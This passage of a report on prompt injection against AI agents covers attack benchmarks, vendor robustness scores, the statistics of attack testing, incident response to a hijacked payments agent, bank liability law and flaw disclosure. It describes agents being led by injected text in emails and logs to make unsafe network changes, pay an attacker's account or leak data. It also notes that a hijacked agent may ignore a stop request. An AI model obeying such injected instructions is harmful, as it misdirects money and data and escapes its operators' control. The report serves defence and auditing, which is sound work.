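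The defences' effect on ordinary work varied widely between models. Stricter instructions raised the share of tasks completed by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Rewording the content made two of the five models slightly easier to attack. A company therefore needs to test a defence with the model it uses.

### Testing risky actions that are legitimate

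*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents that help run computer networks. These agents read fault reports, alerts and logs, and can change the network's configuration. The 130 scenarios include 40 ordinary tasks and 80 attacks, some with false claims that a manager has approved a change. In the other ten, someone really has approved a change and the agent should make it.

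The researchers ran 240 attack trials across three small models. Without protection, the agents took an unsafe action in 82.5% of them. Marking the untrusted text reduced the rate to 18.3%, and having a model review each proposed action without seeing that text reduced it to 10.0%.

The test needs to include approved changes because attacks alone would have made two other protections look almost equally good. Completely blocking the configuration tool reduced unsafe actions to 5.0%, and checking each proposed action against the official approval record reduced them to zero. But blocking the tool also stopped every approved change, while checking the record let them all go ahead.

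The zero is partly a result of the design. A fixed rule blocked any configuration change that did not match the approval record, and Shayoni and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not alter that record. The rule worked in the test under this assumption, but a company would still have to check who can edit its approval records. Each trial also covered only one tool call, so the benchmark does not test attacks that develop over several steps.

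### A public competition

Most benchmarks contain a fixed list of attack methods, but attackers can invent new ones. Dziemian and colleagues studied a large public red-teaming competition, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the participants attacked 13 models in 41 realistic scenarios. They succeeded against every model, including leading ones with defences in place, and produced more than 8,000 successful attacks.

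The 8,000 depends on how many people took part and how often they tried, so it is not a success rate. But a company can use the same method by giving testers a fixed amount of time, letting them see the result of each attempt, and recording how long the first success takes.

### Figures from the developers

Developers publish injection results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model. OpenAI mostly reports robustness scores, where higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 also resisted direct attacks better than those that arrived through tools and outside content.

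Scores also vary with the type of tool. The security company NeuralTrust notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, but 0.910 on function calls, which let developers add their own tools. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 explains that such tests use known attacks, so new ones could still succeed against a model with a perfect score. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

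Anthropic reports attack success rates and often gives the attacker several attempts. According to The Decoder, attackers in Gray Swan's general test succeeded within 15 attempts 2.8% of the time against Claude Fable 5, slightly more often than against Claude Opus 5.

A buyer can't tell from their test results whether GPT-6 Sol or Fable 5 is safer, because the tests used different attacks and tasks. GPT-6 Sol's score of 97.13% implies that about 2.9% of attacks succeeded. Fable 5's figure is 2.8%, measured with the attacker allowed 15 attempts.

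Results can differ just as much within one system card. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, 57.1% succeeded by the 200th.

It is easier to compare models in a test that gives all of them the same tasks and attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* does this with professional work, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its results include these:

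| Model | Attack success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 0.2% to 4.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 1.4% to 7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8% to 11.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |

The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap so much that their order could be due to chance. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon is less likely to be due to chance. PromptArmor sells AI security and designed its attacks to succeed against leading models, so the rates may be higher than a typical attacker would achieve. PromptArmor also ran every model at medium effort. The GPT-6 Astra result may not apply to the newer GPT-6.2, so anyone buying GPT-6.2 would need results for that version.

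Claude Opus 5 also scored 10.0% on FrontierBreach, but no attack on it succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, so its resistance depends heavily on the test.

### What zero successes can show

If a company runs 300 attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%. Suppose each attack has the same probability *p* of success and the trials are independent. The probability that all *n* trials fail is:

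(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.00994, or about 1%

A shortcut for estimating the upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which gives about 5% for 60 trials and about 0.1% for 3,000. Shayoni and colleagues used a more cautious formula for their 240 trials and got an upper limit of 1.58%, compared with 1.25% from the shortcut.

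The calculation applies to ordinary tasks too. In NetInjectBench, the check against approval records allowed the approved change in all 30 trials (ten scenarios with three models), but it could still wrongly block up to about 10% of approved changes.

Repeating the same attack adds less information than trying a new one. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of the automatic checker in Anthropic's coding agent. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. A researcher's targeted attack later succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper limit on the success rate in the commissioned test would be 0.4%. If each scenario always gave the same result, the test would amount to 72 independent trials, and the limit would be about 4%.

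Both limits are far below 60% because they apply only to attacks like those in the test. The low rates measured with injections from the public web also apply only to attacks like those injections.

### Repeated exposure, and attackers who retry

A low success rate can still lead to a loss if a workflow meets enough attacks. In the earlier screening example, the accounts-payable company received five injected messages a month, or 60 a year. If each has a 1% chance of getting past all the protections, the chance of at least one success in a year is:

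1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.453, or about 45%

With 300 such messages the chance would be 95%. If the company reduced the success rate to 0.1%, the chance over 60 messages would fall to about 6%.

This calculation also treats every attempt as independent, which is often wrong when the same attacker keeps trying. Suppose an attacker has 100 different injections, of which one always works and 99 never do. An injection chosen at random has a 1% chance of working. Repeating one that failed achieves nothing, but trying 60 different ones gives a 60% chance of finding the one that works. The attacker can then use that one every time, including against other companies with the same system.

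Real tests also depart from the simple formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for strong attacks on that model after different numbers of attempts:

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | about 38% |
| 100 | 63% | about 99% |

Extra attempts helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, probably because some goals were much harder to achieve than others. But the formula can also underestimate the danger, since an attacker who learns why one attempt failed can improve the next. A workflow should therefore not automatically tell unknown senders which check their message failed.

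### Evidence for an auditor

An auditor who has to judge whether the protections work should ask for:

- **The scope.** This means the list of forbidden outcomes, and the exact versions of the models, prompts, filters, tools and permissions in the test. The auditor can compare these with the workflow in use today.
- **The attacks.** The team should show how many different attacks it used, how often it ran each one, and how many succeeded on an unprotected copy. The auditor also needs to know whether the testers knew about the defences and could change their attacks after a failure.
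- **The raw results.** A percentage should come with the number of trials and successes. Runs that crashed or reached a spending limit should appear separately, since counting them as successful defences makes the system look safer.
- **The scoring.** For each success or failure, the auditor should be able to find the matching payment, email or record change. If a model did the scoring, people should have checked a sample of its verdicts.
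- **The ordinary work.** The team should report completed tasks, false alarms, delays and hours of human review, both with and without the protections.
- **The repairs.** Each successful attack should have a record of the cause, the fix and the result of the new test. The dates should show that the team also tested again after later changes to the workflow.

The auditor should then choose several of the recorded attacks, including some that once succeeded, and watch the team run them against a copy of the current workflow.

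## Responding to an incident and deciding who bears the loss

A workflow that has passed every test can still be compromised by an attack the tests didn't cover. Suppose the company in the accounts-payable example is still running its original workflow when a supplier phones about an overdue payment of €38,000. The company's records show that it paid on Tuesday, but to an account number the supplier doesn't recognise. The number came from an injected instruction in an old email.

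The company's response has eight steps:

1. **Suspend the workflow's permissions.** An administrator revokes the agent's credentials and turns off its triggers. Asking the agent to stop is not enough, because a hijacked agent may not obey. Staff also hold any payments that are waiting to go to the bank.
2. **Preserve the logs and the content the agent read.** Someone copies them to a place the agent can't write to and turns off automatic deletion. This should happen before anyone closes the agent's session, which may contain text that the software hasn't saved.
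3. **Recall or freeze the payments.** The finance team phones the bank's fraud department and asks it to contact the receiving bank.
4. **Find every run that read the same content.** Other payments, answers or decisions may also be wrong.
5. **Clear poisoned memory and indexes.** Otherwise, the instruction can hijack the workflow again after the restart.
6. **Correct decisions and messages already sent.** A person reviews each affected decision against the original documents.
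7. **Notify those affected.** They may include suppliers, customers, job candidates, insurers and regulators.
8. **Restart under tighter limits.** The company first repairs the path that the attack used.

The first three steps are urgent, and different people should start them at the same time. The agent could read the email again within minutes, and the thief can move the money on as soon as it arrives. A recall is only a request and may fail if the receiving account is empty. The FBI advises victims of email payment fraud to contact their bank immediately. With cryptocurrency there is no bank to ask, and most of the money taken from Grok's wallet was recovered only because the person who took it returned it.

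Some notifications are urgent. If a hijacked assistant has sent customers a link to a fake login page, the company should warn them the same day, through a channel the assistant doesn't control.

### Finding everything the injected text reached

To find the affected runs, the company lists every run that read the injected email, then everything those runs wrote, then every run that read any of that. It continues until it finds nothing new.

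Suppose six of the agent's runs read the malicious email and produced a payment proposal, a note in the agent's memory and a summary in the company archive. Another 14 runs later read the note or the summary. The company then has 20 runs to review, but a search for the email alone would find only the first six. It should also search for similar wording, since the attacker may have sent several versions.

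If the company didn't log what each run read, it would have to treat every run since 2 March as suspect. After three months at 6,000 invoices a month, that would be about 18,000 invoices.

The company then deletes the email, the note and the summary from every store a model can read, and keeps one copy of each as evidence. Telling the model to ignore them would leave them in place. Restoring the agent's memory from a backup made before 2 March would be quicker, but would also remove three months of legitimate notes. Afterwards, someone should repeat the searches that used to return the deleted text.

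Correcting a decision can involve people who had no contact with the attacker. If a prompt injection in a CV moved a candidate up a ranking, the employer has to rank the whole group again.

Before the restart, the company adds the attack to its saved tests and runs them on the repaired workflow. Blocking the sender would not be enough, because the next attacker can use another address. After the restart, the agent might at first only read invoices and prepare proposals, while a person checks each account number against the supplier record.

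### When a payment counts as authorised in the United States

A victim's chance of a refund depends largely on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. That is hard to decide when a customer willingly gave an agent access to an account but never wanted the payment it made.

The main US law for consumers is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which regulators apply through Regulation E. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, explains how the law could apply to agents. A consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer generally loses no more than $50. The limit rises to $500 if they miss a two-day deadline, and disappears for some losses if they do not report within 60 days. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

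These limits may not apply if the consumer gave someone else an "access device", such as a card or login details, and that person exceeded their authority. Suppose injected text makes a shopping agent spend $2,000 from a consumer's bank account, and the consumer reports it the next day. The consumer loses at most $50 if the payment was unauthorised, but could lose the full $2,000 if the exception applies.

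A bank could argue that the customer chose to give the agent access, so the exception applies until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments. The customer could reply that a stranger caused the payment, and that the exception does not cover a third party who obtained access through fraud or robbery. But the attacker may never have obtained the login details, and may only have manipulated software that already had them. It is also unclear whether an AI agent, or the company that runs it, is the "person" to whom the customer gave access.

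The Consumer Bankers Association leaves this question open. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), a law firm article, considers the opposite risk, that banks may unwittingly bear the cost of agents' mistakes.

Regulation Z separately limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50. That limit does not apply if the person who used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to do so, which leaves the same uncertainty about AI agents.

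Regulation E does not protect businesses. Their wire transfers are covered by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted. If the bank and the company agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the company usually bears the loss. A hijacked agent that used the company's own credentials would probably pass that procedure. If the accounts-payable company banked in the United States, it would therefore be in a weaker position than a consumer.

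### The gap in UK rules

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but a customer who was grossly negligent with their login details may have to bear the loss. The bank must show that the payment was properly authenticated, and a record that someone used the customer's credentials doesn't necessarily prove that the customer consented.

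Under UK rules that took effect on 7 October 2024, banks must also reimburse most people tricked into authorising a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. The rules protect consumers, very small businesses and small charities, but do not cover card payments, cryptocurrency or transfers abroad.

These two protections might both fail to cover a payment made by a hijacked agent. The bank might treat the payment as authorised because the customer had told the agent to make payments. But the reimbursement rules describe a fraudster who deceives the customer, and here the fraudster deceived only the agent. The customer could argue that deceiving their agent amounts to deceiving them, but the rules were not written with AI agents in mind.

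The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes liability as unresolved. The association expected the Treasury to give some direction on payments by AI agents in the last quarter of 2026, and the Financial Conduct Authority to publish policy statements in 2027 or 2028.

### What the banks say

Six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, ING, New Zealand's ASB, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia) published a report on shopping agents on 22 September 2026. According to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks said customers were enthusiastic about the technology, but it was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Customers feared that an agent might overspend or lose their money to a scam, and did not know whether they would be protected or whom to ask for help.

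The banks also warned that agents might type card details directly into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. A buyer who paid by card for the fake licence in Zscaler's example could ask the card company to reverse the charge, an option that cryptocurrency doesn't offer.

The six banks want sellers and banks to know when an agent is involved in a transaction. They also propose more transparency about how agents make decisions, safeguards for customer data, and compatible systems so that customers and shops can choose between them. The proposals Reuters lists do not include a rule for who pays when an agent is deceived.

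In November, a different group of six banks moved to limit their responsibility. Mark (2026), in *Banks warn customers*, a blog post based on a TechCrunch article, lists them as Citi, PNC, Citizens, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Only Bank of America is in both groups. Under Citi's terms, the bank may treat a thief's transfers as authorised if an agent exposed the customer's login details and the thief used them. Wells Fargo says customers use outside agents at their own risk, and customers are told to keep written proof if they withdraw an agent's access. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, reports that the warnings cover an agent's mistakes as well as hacking.

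Banks have reason to complain about agents they never vetted. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected such agents inside customers' accounts, often because customers shared their passwords in breach of the bank's terms. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may also see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A signed mandate could supply some evidence of that authorisation.

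However, a US bank can't remove a consumer's legal protection just by changing its contract, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let consumers waive their rights under it. The new terms can therefore shift a loss only if the law already allows it, and whether it does is unsettled. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation.

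California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents onto customers, according to a December report by PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Federal banking agencies left agents out of their guidance throughout the year, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach.

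### Card networks, agent providers and consumer groups

The major card networks go further than US law and charge cardholders nothing for unauthorised transactions. But this promise doesn't settle whether a purchase by a deceived agent was unauthorised. Visa's *Agentic commerce* lists authorisation and the allocation of liability among the things that need to change. American Express has announced purchase protection for transactions by agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*.

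The card companies have a commercial reason to reassure people. Mastercard's *The race for intent* reports that only one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase on its own, and that most financial institutions expect fraud to increase significantly as such purchases become more common.

Companies that offer agents or accounts for them may put the risk on the user. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, the terms of Robinhood, an investment platform, make the customer responsible for "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". Robinhood does limit how much the customer can lose by keeping the agent's money in a separate account, which has spending limits and a button to shut the agent off.

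A customer might sue the agent's provider instead, but participants at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many people would do this over small losses. Legal costs can exceed the loss, and many online services' contracts bar customers from suing as a group.

Consumer groups are concerned about more than fraud. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* raises the question of how identity, consent, loyalty and accountability will work when a person no longer presses the "buy" button. A human agent's duty of loyalty normally includes disclosing conflicts of interest to the client. It is unsettled whether that duty applies to software or to the company behind it. If it did, an AI agent's provider might have to disclose that a shop was paying for recommendations.

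The Consumer Bankers Association suggests the industry could write its own rules for everyone involved, as the card networks did. This could be quicker than legislation, but the companies writing the rules would also decide how much of the loss their customers bear.

### Which incidents an organisation has to report

No general law requires organisations to report every prompt injection. The duty usually depends on the harm and the type of organisation. These are some of the main rules:

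| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | A major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| US banking regulators' notification rule | A serious computer-security incident at a bank | 36 hours after determining that it qualifies |
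| US Securities and Exchange Commission rules | A material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Usually four business days after judging it material |
| The EU's AI Act | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Usually 15 days after the provider becomes aware of it |

The 72 hours include weekends, so a company that discovers a breach at 16:00 on Friday has until 16:00 on Monday. It can send an initial report and add details later. If the breach poses a high risk to individuals, the company also has to tell them without undue delay. Every US state has its own breach law.

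The €38,000 payment might not count as a data breach if the supplier is a company and the attacker saw no personal data. If the same email also made the agent send out names and bank details, the incident probably would count. A breach can involve changing data as well as disclosing it, so altering a job candidate's record could also qualify.

The AI Act classes many CV screeners as high-risk. A manipulated ranking would not automatically count as a serious incident under the Act, but it could if it breached laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so an employer would need to check whether they apply yet.

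Public incident databases are separate from these legal duties. The OECD classifies an event as an incident if an AI system contributed to actual harm, and as a hazard if harm was only plausible, as with Grok's token launches. The AI Incident Database also counts near misses as incidents. A failed attack could therefore be an incident in the AI Incident Database and a hazard in the OECD's, and not every entry can be counted as a loss.

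### When developers disclose a flaw

Researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the developer time to fix it. The developer can then publish a security advisory and obtain a CVE number, a standard identifier in a public catalogue of software flaws. Many organisations use scanners that compare their software with this catalogue.

Developers do not disclose prompt injection flaws consistently. Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid Aonan Guan for reports about their coding agents but published no advisories. Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email that made Copilot leak internal data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

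GitHub said that Guan had found a known limitation of the architecture. This explanation has some force, because a CVE number normally refers to a fault in particular versions of a product, and an update may reduce an injection weakness without removing it. Developers also often argue that customers don't need an advisory if they have nothing to install, and that publishing details too early helps attackers.

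The objection is that users cannot protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. Some projects stay pinned to one version of a component, so they never receive a repair made in a newer one, and their scanners may not warn them if the flaw has no CVE number. Even after the developer repairs the flaw on its own servers, customers may need to search their logs and replace credentials that an attacker could have stolen. The model's weakness may be general, but an advisory can describe which commands and secrets a particular version of an agent can access.

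Cline's case supports arguments both for and against publishing a flaw. Publication prompted Cline to fix the flaw after a private report had not, but an attacker used a stolen token before the company had cancelled every exposed credential.

An advisory can be useful without the injected text if it gives the affected versions, what an outsider had to control, what the agent could reach, and the dates of exposure. A customer can then search its logs for that period and decide which credentials to replace.
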